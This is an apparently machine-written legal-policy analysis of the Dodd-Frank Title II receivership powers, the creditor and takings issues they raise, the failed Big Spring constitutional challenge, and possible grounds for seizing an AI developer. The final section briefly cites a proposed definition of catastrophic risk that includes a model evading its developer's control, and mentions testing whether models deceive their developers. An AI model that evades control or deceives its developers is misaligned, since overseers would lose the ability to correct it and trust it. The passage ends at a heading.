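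A firm that can plausibly claim to be solvent has a strong due process argument in theory, and so do its shareholders. The argument is much weaker for a firm that has plainly stopped paying its debts. Even a strong argument could lose in practice, because the judge would have to decide it during a possible panic, with the Treasury Secretary warning of the consequences.

### Merrill's repair

Merrill would move the judge from before the seizure to after it, as the House bill did. The process would then work as follows:

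1. The Secretary makes the same findings, with the same recommendations from the regulators, and appoints the receiver in confidence.
2. The receiver immediately stops creditors from collecting, and takes over or transfers the financial contracts that trading partners might otherwise end.
3. Everyone affected gets notice, which no longer threatens to start a run before the receiver is in control.
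4. Any of them can ask a court to set the appointment aside. The court may consider every issue, without deference to the Secretary and without a deadline.

A court would almost certainly find this constitutional, because it closely follows the bank laws that judges have upheld. It would also give creditors and shareholders a hearing they don't have now. The House bill gave only the seized firm the right to sue, so Congress would have to extend that right to creditors and shareholders.

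The main objection to a later hearing is that a court can rarely give the firm back. Merrill concedes that judges would be reluctant to undo a receivership, and relies mainly on the deterrent effect of review, as he does for banks. But he also argues that money damages are not enough because nobody can put a firm together again after its assets are sold. This creates some tension in his position, since the same would be true if the sale came before the later hearing.

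A seized institution can be returned, as the Long Beach association was. The agency's successor canceled the seizure order in January 1948, twenty months after the takeover, and gave the association back to its officers (Hall, 1954, *Federal Home Loan Bank v. Long Beach Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n*). By 1954 the association had about 30,000 savers, compared with the roughly 20,000 whom the shareholders had claimed to represent in 1946.

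The recovery was expensive. While in charge, Ammann had signed notes for $6.3 million to the regional Home Loan Bank, which later sued the association to collect. According to Hall (1953), the record for one appeal in *Mallonee v. Fahey* filled about 12,000 printed pages, and the litigation was still going on seven years after the seizure.

The association also had the advantage of staying in operation as a single business, because Ammann was a conservator. Under Title II, the FDIC must liquidate a firm it takes over, and it has good reason to sell the best parts quickly, before customers leave. Once another company has absorbed those parts, a judge who finds the seizure unlawful has little to return.

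Post-seizure review would therefore work better if Congress also limited what the receiver could do before the court ruled. The receiver could run the business and pay urgent debts, but it would need the judge's permission for any irreversible sale, and the court would have to rule within weeks. Merrill's proposal includes neither requirement. Waiting could lower a failing bank's sale price, because buyers offer less as customers leave. A profitable AI developer doesn't depend on lenders who can withdraw their money overnight, so its receiver could more easily wait for a ruling, though key researchers might resign in the meantime.

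## What the receiver does, and what creditors and owners lose

Once the Treasury Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, it holds the powers of the firm's directors, officers and shareholders. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC can run the business, collect what the firm is owed, hire and dismiss staff, and sell any of the firm's assets without approval from a court, customer or creditor. Mergers still need the usual approvals from other federal agencies, though the waiting periods are short.

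The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver of failing subsidiaries, other than insured banks, insurance companies and certain brokers. It and the Secretary must first agree that this would protect the economy and help to wind up the parent. This requires no Federal Reserve vote or court petition, so only the parent company has the protection of the one-day hearing.

### Contracts and claims

The FDIC can cancel any contract or lease that it considers burdensome, if doing so helps wind up the firm in an orderly way. The other side can claim its direct losses but not its lost profits. A landlord gets the rent due up to the cancellation and nothing for the rest of the lease.

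Many of the firm's own suppliers and trading partners have contracts that let them leave if the firm fails. Title II suspends these rights and also lets the FDIC pause lawsuits:

| What other people must put off | For how long |
|---|---|
| Ending a derivative or similar financial contract because of the receivership | Until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day |
| Ending most other contracts, or taking possession of the firm's property | 90 days, unless the FDIC agrees |
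| Pursuing a lawsuit that involves the firm | Up to 90 days, if the FDIC asks |

If the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver on a Friday evening, derivatives traders normally have to wait until late on Monday before they can use the receivership as a reason to end their contracts. If the FDIC moves a trader's contracts to a healthy company in that time, the trader can no longer end them for that reason. The FDIC must move all of a trader's contracts or none, so it can't keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest.

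Creditors get at least 90 days to file their claims. The FDIC then has 180 days to accept or reject each one, and any claim it hasn't decided by then counts as rejected. A creditor who disagrees has 60 days to sue in federal district court, but can ask only for money.

### The bridge financial company

The FDIC can move the parts of the firm worth keeping into a bridge financial company, a temporary company that it charters and whose directors it appoints. The bridge pays no taxes and can operate without capital. It isn't a federal agency, and its staff don't become government employees. The FDIC can't transfer more debts than assets to it, and the bridge can't take on any obligation to the old shareholders.

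A bridge company can last for two years, and the FDIC can grant up to three one-year extensions. The U.S. Code separately limits the receivership to three years. The FDIC's chair can add a year by certifying to Congress that more time would protect financial stability and get a better price for the assets. A second extra year also requires the Treasury Secretary's agreement. After five years, the receivership can continue only to finish lawsuits, and it must end within 90 days after the last one ends.

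### The plan to let only the parent fail

The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes how the agency would use these powers on one of the eight largest and most connected US banking groups. Under its "single point of entry" strategy, only the parent company goes into receivership. The subsidiaries, including the bank that holds customers' deposits, stay open.

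The strategy depends on a Federal Reserve rule that makes these parent companies issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. The people who hold that debt can absorb losses without running, because they can't demand their money back early. The FDIC would proceed as follows:

1. It takes over the parent and charters a bridge.
2. It moves nearly all the parent's assets to the bridge, mainly the parent's shares in its subsidiaries and its loans to them. Secured debts probably move too, with their collateral.
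3. It leaves the shareholders and most unsecured lenders behind in the receivership. The bridge therefore starts with many assets and few debts.
4. It appoints a new board and chief executive, drawing on a list of people it has already vetted, and keeps most other staff. The new managers handle daily business, but the FDIC must approve major decisions, such as selling a division.
5. The bridge covers the subsidiaries' losses, for example by forgiving loans that the parent made to them.
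6. The managers sell or close some businesses and restructure the rest, and independent experts value what remains.
7. A successor company issues new shares and bonds, and the receivership gives these to the old creditors to settle their claims.

The FDIC expects the process to take at least nine months. The old parent disappears, but much of its business survives, owned by its former lenders. That is closer to a Chapter 11 reorganization than to what most people call a liquidation.

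The plan doesn't bind the FDIC, and it wouldn't suit every firm. Large regional banking groups keep almost all their business inside the bank, so the FDIC would generally put the bank into ordinary bank receivership and leave the parent company to file for bankruptcy.

Nobody knows whether the plan would work. When Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, released it, he conceded that until the agency succeeds "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). According to American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, Switzerland set aside its own plan for Credit Suisse because officials feared that writing off the bank's bail-in bonds, which existed to absorb such losses, would start a panic in world markets.

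That is a serious objection, because the American plan also requires officials to impose heavy losses on bondholders during a crisis. Title II gives them less discretion, since unsecured creditors must bear losses once a receivership begins. But officials who fear the effect on markets can decide not to begin one.

### What the FDIC has no choice about

Besides liquidating the firm, the FDIC must meet several conditions that the U.S. Code applies to every case. It must:

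- determine that its action is necessary for US financial stability, and not for the purpose of preserving the firm
- pay shareholders nothing until it has paid every other claim and repaid the Treasury
- make unsecured creditors bear losses in the legal order of priority
- remove the managers and directors who were responsible for the failure
- take no shares in the firm

The ban on taking shares is probably a response to the rescue of AIG, in which the government took almost 80% of the company. Under Title II, the government can control a firm completely for up to five years, but it can't profit from the firm's recovery as a shareholder.

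Congress didn't define "responsible" in this provision. That matters mainly for managers, since the whole board loses its seats anyway. The FDIC can sue directors and officers for gross negligence. It can also recover the previous two years' pay from any senior executive or director who was "substantially responsible" for the firm's condition, or pay from any period if there was fraud.

### Who gets paid, and how much

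Secured creditors have a claim on particular assets, so they get paid from those assets. If the collateral is worth less than the debt, they join the unsecured creditors for the difference. The FDIC pays unsecured claims in this order, and each group must receive everything it is owed before the next gets anything:

1. the receiver's administrative expenses
2. money owed to the United States, including what the FDIC has borrowed from the Treasury
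3. wages that ordinary employees earned in the previous 180 days, up to a cap of $11,725 each before adjustment for inflation
4. contributions to employee benefit plans, also up to a cap
5. general creditors, such as most bondholders and suppliers
6. lenders who agreed to rank behind the general creditors
7. pay owed to senior executives and directors
8. shareholders

Under the U.S. Code, the first group, administrative expenses, includes any obligation that the FDIC considers necessary and appropriate for a smooth liquidation. Money the FDIC spends to keep the business running leaves less for the groups below, unless it raises the firm's value by at least as much.

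Suppose a firm owes $60 billion to secured creditors and $150 billion to general creditors, and the receiver has no expenses. The FDIC sells the assets for $180 billion. Secured creditors take $60 billion, assuming their collateral covers the debt, and general creditors share the other $120 billion, or 80 cents on the dollar. The general creditors are still owed $30 billion, so the shareholders get nothing.

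The guaranteed minimum depends on what a Chapter 7 liquidation would have paid. Suppose a bankruptcy trustee, selling in a hurry, would have raised only $150 billion:

| | Title II receivership | Chapter 7 liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets | $180 billion | $150 billion |
| Paid to secured creditors | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Left for general creditors | $120 billion | $90 billion |
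| General creditors' share of each dollar owed | 80 cents | 60 cents |
| Paid to shareholders | Nothing | Nothing |

The minimum is therefore 60 cents, and these creditors have received more than Title II guarantees. But the minimum depends on an estimate of what a sale that never took place would have raised. If the trustee would have raised $165 billion, the minimum rises to 70 cents. A creditor who thinks the FDIC's estimate is too low can sue, but would have to convince a judge that the assets would have sold for more in a panic.

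The guarantee doesn't resolve the creditors' complaint that a reorganization might have paid more. If Chapter 11 would have produced $195 billion, the general creditors would have received 90 cents on the dollar, 10 cents more than they actually got, and the guarantee wouldn't compensate them for the difference.

The FDIC may pay some creditors more than others in the same group if it decides this is necessary to raise the value of the assets, reduce losses, or keep essential operations going. States that held the debt of financial firms later sued over this power. If the FDIC paid in full $10 billion owed to suppliers whose services the bridge needs, the remaining creditors would share $110 billion against debts of $140 billion, and get about 79 cents on the dollar instead of 80. The FDIC has adopted a rule against making these extra payments to shareholders, subordinated lenders or holders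 of long-term debt, so in practice suppliers and short-term creditors would benefit most.

### Borrowing from the Treasury

A seized firm may need cash long before the FDIC can sell its assets. The FDIC can get that cash from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which is in effect a line of credit from the Treasury. Congress didn't fill the fund in advance, so the FDIC borrows only after it becomes receiver.

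The FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the firm's total assets, based on the latest accounts, during the first 30 days. After that, the limit is 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. If the firm in the example had last reported assets of $220 billion, the FDIC could borrow $22 billion at first. Later it could borrow up to $162 billion if assets with a fair value of $180 billion were all available for repayment, but it would need the Treasury to agree to a repayment schedule.

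The FDIC expects to rely on private lenders where it can and to use the fund as a backup. It can also use the fund to guarantee private loans, which may reduce how much public money it pays out. It would charge a fee for these guarantees.

Congress set the interest rate on the Treasury's loans above the average rate that companies pay, which discourages the FDIC from borrowing for longer than it needs to. But few private lenders would offer a collapsing firm a rate close to that average, so critics have some reason to call the fund a subsidy, even if the Treasury gets all its money back.

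The FDIC repays the Treasury's loans from the firm's assets, ahead of almost all other claims. If that isn't enough, it must recover the extra money it paid to favored creditors, except payments that kept essential operations going. If the Treasury is still short, the FDIC must charge other financial firms, including those with at least $50 billion in assets. Larger and riskier firms pay a higher rate. The FDIC must collect enough to repay each loan within five years, but the Treasury can approve an extension if meeting the deadline would seriously harm the financial system.

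By law, taxpayers can't bear any losses from a Title II receivership. That protection depends on how many healthy firms are left to charge. According to Massman, Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told an FDIC advisory committee in 2012 that a crisis was more likely to involve several large firms failing together. The FDIC would then have more Treasury loans to repay and fewer firms to charge. It could wait for the survivors to recover, but the Treasury would be lending for much longer than Congress planned.

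### Could anyone claim compensation?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Several groups might bring takings claims over a receivership, but these wouldn't stop it, because a takings claim normally leads to a payment rather than the return of the property.

Secured creditors have the strongest property rights. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let bankrupt farmers keep mortgaged farms for five years on terms that took away much of the lender's security. Title II mostly avoids this problem by leaving secured claims intact. A creditor may have to wait 90 days to take the collateral, but bankruptcy imposes similar delays.

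A harder case is one where the bridge needs a loan and offers the new lender an equal or better claim on property already pledged to someone else. The FDIC must first prove in court that the existing lender has adequate protection, so a takings claim would probably succeed only if the court had badly overestimated the property's value.

An executive who has to return two years' pay could argue that the money was already hers. The best precedent for her is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the Supreme Court blocked a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business. But only four justices called this a taking, and the fifth relied on due process. Title II reaches back a much shorter time and requires the executive to have been substantially responsible for the failure. Disputing that responsibility looks more promising than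 a takings claim.

The firms that the FDIC charges to repay the Treasury may have done nothing wrong, but their takings claim looks weak. The government would call the charge a tax or a fee, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes and user fees are not takings. The government could also argue that these firms benefit when the FDIC prevents a panic.

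Shareholders lose the most, but courts have usually refused to compensate the owners of seized banks. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the owner of a California savings association sought compensation, arguing that federal officials had physically occupied its property. The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals of such claims against the government, rejected the claim. The court reasoned that the association had entered a heavily regulated business and accepted federal deposit insurance, so it had no right to keep officials out when the law allowed them to take over. For the same reasons, its owner had no basis for expecting compensation.

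The same court followed this reasoning in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), which concerned a New York bank that the Comptroller of the Currency had declared insolvent. In 2022 it relied on these cases to reject claims by shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Those companies have no deposit insurance but do have federal charters and a long history of federal control.

As with due process, this reasoning fits a bank holding company better than an investment firm. The government could reply that anyone who has bought shares in an investment firm since 2010 knew about Title II, but the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying property after a restriction takes effect doesn't automatically defeat a takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court also refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that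 the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. Doing business in a regulated market may not by itself waive the right to compensation.

Even shareholders who won in court might receive very little, because compensation depends on what they lost. In a 2015 case about the AIG rescue, a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the company's shares in return for its loan. He awarded nothing, because without the loan the shareholders would probably have lost everything in bankruptcy. An appeals court later threw out the claim, ruling that the shareholder who brought it had no right to sue over the deal.

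Suppose instead that the firm in the example was solvent, worth $240 billion as a running business and owing $210 billion. Its shares were then worth $30 billion, and the FDIC's sale for $180 billion destroyed that value. Title II would probably give the shareholders nothing, because it limits the FDIC's liability to what they would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation, and the $150 billion raised that way wouldn't have covered the debts. A court that found a taking would normally award the market value of the shares instead, which could be the full $30 billion. Owners of a profitable AI developer could claim far more.

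## Why the lawsuit against Title II failed

The main lawsuit against Title II failed because a district court in 2013 and an appeals court in 2015 both held that the challengers had sued too early. The government has never used Title II, so nobody has yet suffered the kind of loss the judges required. The constitutional objections remain untested, because neither court decided whether Title II is constitutional and no later case appears to have gone further.

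### The bank, the advocacy groups and the states

State National Bank, a community bank in Big Spring, Texas, sued in Washington in June 2012, joined by two advocacy groups, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the 60 Plus Association. Much of their complaint concerned parts of the Dodd-Frank Act other than Title II, especially the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Eleven states joined later to challenge only Title II, three in 2012 and eight in February 2013, according to Legal Newsline's *Federal judge tosses Dodd-Frank challenge, plaintiffs say they will appeal*.

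The plaintiffs made three claims against Title II:

- It violates the separation of powers, because the Treasury Secretary can order a liquidation with little guidance from Congress and no meaningful oversight.
- It violates due process, because a firm and its creditors can lose their property without proper notice or a hearing.
- It violates the rule that bankruptcy laws must be uniform, because officials choose which firms to liquidate this way and which creditors to favor.

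In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Second Amended Complaint* (2013), the government argued only that none of the plaintiffs was entitled to sue yet. It didn't defend Title II against these claims. *The District Court's Ruling in State National Bank of Big Spring* (2013), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, says its writer noticed this weakness as soon as the bank sued. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle dismissed the whole case on 1 August 2013.

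### The pension-fund argument

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The injury must have happened or be imminent. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning it has developed far enough for a judge to decide it without guessing what will happen. Both rules come from Article III, which limits federal courts to real disputes.

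The states based their standing on bonds, since most of them had pension funds that had invested in firms Title II could reach. They argued that the FDIC's power to pay some creditors more than others of the same rank had already injured them. They compared their property rights to a bundle of sticks and said Congress had removed one of the sticks, the right to equal treatment in bankruptcy.

The argument makes some economic sense. Suppose a pension fund holds $100 million of a firm's bonds. The firm has a 0.5% chance of entering a Title II receivership in a given year, the FDIC then has a 20% chance of favoring other creditors, and this would cost the fund 10 cents on the dollar. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a careful buyer would pay slightly less for the bonds. But the states had no evidence that their bonds had lost any value. Huvelle also pointed out that some creditors might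 do better under Title II, because its purpose is to preserve the value of the firm's assets.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*, she listed what would have to happen before the states lost money:

1. A large financial company whose debt they held would have to be in default or in danger of default.
2. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Secretary would all have to choose Title II over bankruptcy.
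3. The states would have to lose more than they would have lost in bankruptcy.

The government had argued that the states were especially unlikely to recover less under Title II than in bankruptcy, because Title II guarantees creditors at least what they would get in a Chapter 7 liquidation. Judge Huvelle accepted that some creditors could still do worse than in Chapter 11, but nobody could know whether the states would be among them. She also held that the claims were not ripe and that striking down all of Title II before anyone had used it would be "the height of imprudence".

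The D.C. Circuit agreed in July 2015. In *State Natl Bank of Big Spring v. Jacob Lew*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh objected that the states' theory would let virtually any investor challenge any bankruptcy law before a bankruptcy had begun, and he knew of no case that had allowed this (Kavanaugh, 2015).

He also rejected the argument that losing the statutory right to equal treatment was an injury in itself. People can sue when an agency denies them a right that a statute gives them, but here Congress had replaced the statute, so the states no longer had that right.

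Merrill had doubted the states' standing for another reason. An injury from unequal payments has nothing to do with the sealed hearing or the 24-hour limit, so even a proven loss on the bonds might not have let the states challenge how the receiver is appointed.

The same appeals court let the bank challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because the Bureau regulated the bank and the bank was already spending money to comply with a rule on international money transfers. That part of the case continued without the Title II claims until January 2019, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

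### Suing before any petition

A lawsuit filed before a seizure would avoid many of Title II's restrictions. The judge would have no 24-hour deadline, the case could be public, and there would be no receiver to restrain. But the plaintiff would have to show that a seizure is imminent, which is difficult while officials keep their plans secret.

A large financial company would be a better plaintiff than its bondholders, but it might still lack standing while it was healthy, because Title II requires almost nothing of it then. The firm may spend a lot on its plan for an orderly bankruptcy, but a different part of the Dodd-Frank Act requires that plan. The U.S. Department of Justice argued against the Texas bank that a cost imposed under one power can't support a challenge to another, and it would presumably make the same argument here. A firm with good evidence that lenders charged it more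 because of Title II would have a stronger case for standing.

A firm's best chance to sue early might come if it learned that the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards had recommended its seizure. The harm would then be imminent, but the firm might have only hours to sue. It would also need a legal basis other than the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Secretary would not yet have made a final decision to challenge. Merrill would rely on *Ex parte Young* (1908), which lets people ask a court to stop officials from enforcing an unconstitutional law.

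States can't count on easier standing rules. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court gave states "special solicitude" when it considered their standing, and the eleven states that challenged Title II relied on that decision. But Kavanaugh also wrote the Court's opinion in *United States v. Texas* (2023), which rejected two states' challenge to immigration enforcement priorities and warned against basing standing on indirect costs to state budgets.

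*Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) is more encouraging for early challengers. A maker of police body cameras and an accountant each faced a proceeding before a federal agency, and each argued that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The government wanted them to go through the proceeding before appealing. The Supreme Court let them go straight to a district court, because a later appeal could not undo the "here-and-now injury" of an illegitimate proceeding.

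*Axon* would not have helped the eleven states' suit, because they faced no proceeding. It could help a firm that sued after receiving the Secretary's notice but before the Secretary filed the petition. The government would answer that the district judge in the Title II proceeding can hear the constitutional objection immediately. The firm would have to argue that a proceeding the judge must decide within 24 hours is no real substitute for an ordinary lawsuit.

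### Objecting during the 24 hours

The ideal time for a firm to challenge the law would normally be after the Secretary files the petition, when its standing is obvious and it needs no separate basis for suing because it is defending itself. Under Title II, however, the 24-hour limit covers both the constitutional argument and the dispute over the firm's finances, and creditors and shareholders can't take part.

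The rules on appeal also favor the government. Merrill notes that if the judge blocked the petition on constitutional grounds, the government could appeal and ask for emergency relief. If the judge granted the petition, the firm could appeal but could not get a stay.

The firm should still raise every constitutional objection it has, even if only in a few sentences. Appeals courts usually refuse to consider arguments that a party didn't make in the lower court. They might make an exception for a firm that had only a day to prepare, but its lawyers would be unwise to count on that.

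### Suing after the FDIC takes over

Shareholders and creditors usually learn of the case only after the takeover. By then, Title II forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the receiver's powers, except as the law itself provides, and limits any remedy against the FDIC to money damages.

Judges have broadly interpreted nearly identical wording in the law on failed banks. In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. FDIC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit held that a preservation group could not block the FDIC's sale of a property, even though the group argued that the sale would violate a federal preservation law.

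Even a court order issued before the takeover may not last. On 13 August 2009, Bank of America obtained an order that stopped Colonial Bank from selling disputed loans. Colonial went into receivership the next day, and the FDIC asked the court to lift the order. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2010 that such restrictions could not bind the FDIC as receiver. Someone who won an early order against a firm, rather than against the Secretary, could lose the order's protection in the same way.

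In 2024 a federal court in California quoted language from the D.C. Circuit case under which the bar protects the FDIC only while it stays within its "constitutionally permitted" powers. A shareholder could argue that a receiver appointed through an unconstitutional hearing has no such powers. That argument would greatly broaden the exception, since it would let almost any constitutional claim avoid the bar.

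Merrill distinguishes between objections to the receiver's powers and objections to the hearing that led to its appointment. He thinks the bar blocks a claim that the FDIC is paying creditors unequally, but perhaps not a claim that the one-day hearing was unconstitutional. He suggests raising the second kind of claim through a Rule 60(b) motion to set aside the judgment.

Such a motion would meet several obstacles:

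- Rule 60(b) allows relief for "a party or its legal representative". Shareholders and creditors were not parties to the sealed case, and the FDIC now controls the firm.
- If the petition succeeded automatically, the government could argue that the judge never issued a judgment to reopen.
- Title II makes the decision final and allows appeals only under its own rules, which might exclude this kind of motion.
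- Canceling the receiver's appointment would "affect" its powers about as much as any order could.

The old board seems best placed to file the motion, because Title II lets it appeal after the takeover. It could argue that the judgment is void because the firm had no fair chance to be heard. Courts sometimes set aside judgments for that reason.

The states had warned Huvelle that if they couldn't sue early, the bar would stop them from ever making their case. She called this incorrect, but the two precedents she cited allowed constitutional challenges before the government enforced a law, so they don't show how a court could undo a receivership. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that states injured by a future liquidation could "seek to raise" their arguments then, and that the government accepted this. Government lawyers would find it awkward to argue that no court may ever hear such claims,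 though they could still argue that the only remedy is money.

### Whether money is enough

Merrill expects that whenever the challenge comes, the government will argue that money is enough, because courts normally issue an injunction only to prevent harm that money can't repair.

The argument is weak against owners who deny that the government had any right to seize the firm, partly because they may be unable to sue anyone for damages afterward. In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), the Supreme Court held that people can't sue a federal agency for damages directly under the Constitution. The Tucker Act may not cover due process violations either.

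*Axon* supports the owners, because the Court treated an illegitimate proceeding as a harm that later relief can't undo. But a federal appeals court in Denver held in *Leachco v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024) that *Axon* concerns which court may hear a case and does not by itself entitle anyone to an injunction.

### Uniform bankruptcy laws

The Constitution lets Congress pass "uniform Laws on the subject of Bankruptcies throughout the United States". The leading case on uniformity is *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. Gibbons* (1982). Congress had passed a law for one bankrupt railroad, the Rock Island, requiring it to pay up to $75 million to workers whom other railroads didn't hire. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it applied to a single debtor.

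The government tried to defend the Rock Island law under Congress's power over commerce, which has no uniformity rule. The Court rejected this defense because it would let Congress avoid the rule whenever it wanted. It treated any law that divides a debtor's property among creditors as a bankruptcy law, and Merrill concludes that Title II is also a bankruptcy law. The government might reply that Title II resembles bank receivership, which has long been separate from bankruptcy, but *Gibbons* makes that hard to argue.

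In *Siegel v. Fitzgerald* (2022), the Court applied the uniformity rule to bankruptcy fees. Congress had raised the fees for large Chapter 11 cases in most of the country, but courts in Alabama and North Carolina, which have a separate system, delayed the increase. The bankrupt retailer Circuit City paid about $632,000 in Virginia and would have paid about $56,000 in either of those states. The Court held unanimously that Congress could not treat debtors differently by region without a good reason. *Siegel* shows that the Court still enforces the rule, but it doesn't help much against Title II, which applies equally in every state.

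*Gibbons* is closer, but Title II, unlike the Rock Island law, names no firm. Congress wrote one set of rules for ordinary bankruptcies and another for failures that threaten financial stability, and it let officials choose between them. Congress has long had separate insolvency rules for railroads and banks, and *Gibbons* itself allows Congress to distinguish between classes of debtors.

Title II is open to challenge because it gives officials so much discretion over when to use it. Congress can't give an agency a power that Congress itself lacks, so it could not authorize the Treasury to write special bankruptcy rules for one company. Merrill thinks Title II comes close to doing that, because officials might use it only once in decades, based on findings that courts mostly can't review. He thinks clear criteria and ordinary judicial review would probably solve the problem. Even without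 them, he doubts that courts would extend *Gibbons* to a general statute. That seems right, because the rules that apply after a seizure are the same for every firm, and only the decision to use them is discretionary.

A law for seizing AI developers might fall outside the uniformity rule. This is an inference from *Gibbons*, not a published proposal. If officials seized a solvent developer and its creditors were still paid on time, the law would probably not be a bankruptcy law. If the law also canceled debts or divided the company's property among creditors, a definition that fit only one developer would make it much like the Rock Island law.

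The states' complaint about unequal payments to creditors is weaker. Merrill reads the Constitution as protecting debtors from being singled out, not as guaranteeing every creditor the same share. A law that chose which creditors to pay by lottery would be a bad law, he argues, but it could apply uniformly to every bankruptcy. The government also argued in the Big Spring case that the FDIC would use its power to pay creditors unequally only in narrow circumstances, such as paying utilities to keep the lights on.

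Creditors who won a uniformity challenge might still gain little. In 2024, the Supreme Court refused to order refunds for debtors who had paid the higher fees in the *Siegel* dispute, holding that equal fees in the future were enough. A court that objected to unequal payments under Title II could similarly strike down the FDIC's power to make them and leave the rest of the receivership in place.

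## What would replace insolvency as the ground for seizing an AI developer

Title II's central ground for seizure is that a company is in default or in danger of default, which doesn't fit a profitable AI developer with a dangerous model. Any replacement would have to serve several purposes that insolvency now serves.

Insolvency is partly measurable. Officials may have to guess what a mortgage security is worth, but they can verify a missed payment, and an outside accountant can check most of the rest. The owners of an insolvent company also have little left to lose, so a mistaken seizure costs them far less than it would cost the owners of a thriving company. And a Treasury Secretary who dislikes a bank's chief executive still has to show that the bank is failing before seizing it.

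Insolvency explains why the government appoints a receiver, because someone has to divide what is left when a firm can't pay all its creditors. A dangerous model doesn't create that problem. The government needs control of the model, and running the whole company is only one way to get it.

### Financial collapse of a developer the government relies on

At least one published plan applies Title II to AI developers, and it keeps insolvency as the trigger. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, written in case an AI investment bubble bursts, would give a new agency called FDIC-Tech an "Orderly Liquidation Authority" over technology companies. A council of five agency heads would first designate the companies that hospitals, banks and government offices can't easily replace. FDIC-Tech would then take over any designated company that was failing or likely to fail.

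In a Title II receivership, the FDIC must liquidate the firm and may not take shares in it. FDIC-Tech would instead take all the shares, assume the senior debts, and turn a failed AI laboratory into a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It could also forbid managers from deleting the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. New Consensus worries that the weights would be sold in an ordinary bankruptcy to the highest bidder, possibly a foreign adversary.

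Accountants and lenders could quickly determine whether an AI developer is insolvent, at least when it stops paying its bills. Comparing its assets with its debts would be harder than for a bank, because model weights have no regular market price and lose value as rivals release better models.

If default were the ground for seizure, the government could abuse it by causing the default itself. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release. Officials could push a developer into default by blocking a release for those months and canceling the government's own contracts, and then seize it. This ground also would not let the government seize a dangerous developer that was financially sound.

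### A dangerous capability

Congress could instead let officials seize a developer because of what its model can do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, contains a detailed definition of the danger. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

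- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The numbers refer to harm that hasn't happened yet, so they are less precise than they look. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", which gives officials about as much discretion as the word "likely" does in Title II.

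Testing could reduce the guesswork, and the Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up classified testing at the Energy Department and let the department demand a model's code, training data and weights.

The testers' speed depends on their staffing. OpenAI has proposed mandatory CAISI tests before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline.

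Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that a law can refer directly to dangerous properties, because experts disagree about what those properties are and how to measure them. This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Testers can measure hacking ability by having a model attack real software, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. It is still much harder to establish whether a model would deceive its developer.

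Even a good test may be too weak a basis for seizure. Suppose one model in 50 has a dangerous capability, and a test detects it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. That may be accurate enough to justify a two-week pause, but not to justify taking a company from its owners.

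Officials could also easily use a capability test as a pretext. Leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, so several would meet the test at about the same time, and officials could seize the one they liked least.

### Stolen model weights

The theft of a model's weights is an event that investigators can establish from computer logs and other evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report unauthorized access to its weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, but a skilled thief might go unnoticed for months.

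Seizing a developer would usually be a poor response to the theft of its model, because seizure doesn't recover the stolen copy and the developer is the victim of the crime. The case for seizure is better if thieves are still inside the developer's network and its managers won't act, or if the developer has ignored repeated warnings and is about to train a more dangerous model.

Unauthorized access is harder for officials to invent than a dangerous capability, but they could stretch the term, which would include one curious employee opening a file. Congress could limit the ground to serious thefts, but "serious" would be hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident four years after Congress passed the 2022 law requiring such reports.

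Staff would also have a strong reason not to look for thefts if reporting one could cause the owners to lose their company.

### Loss of control of a system

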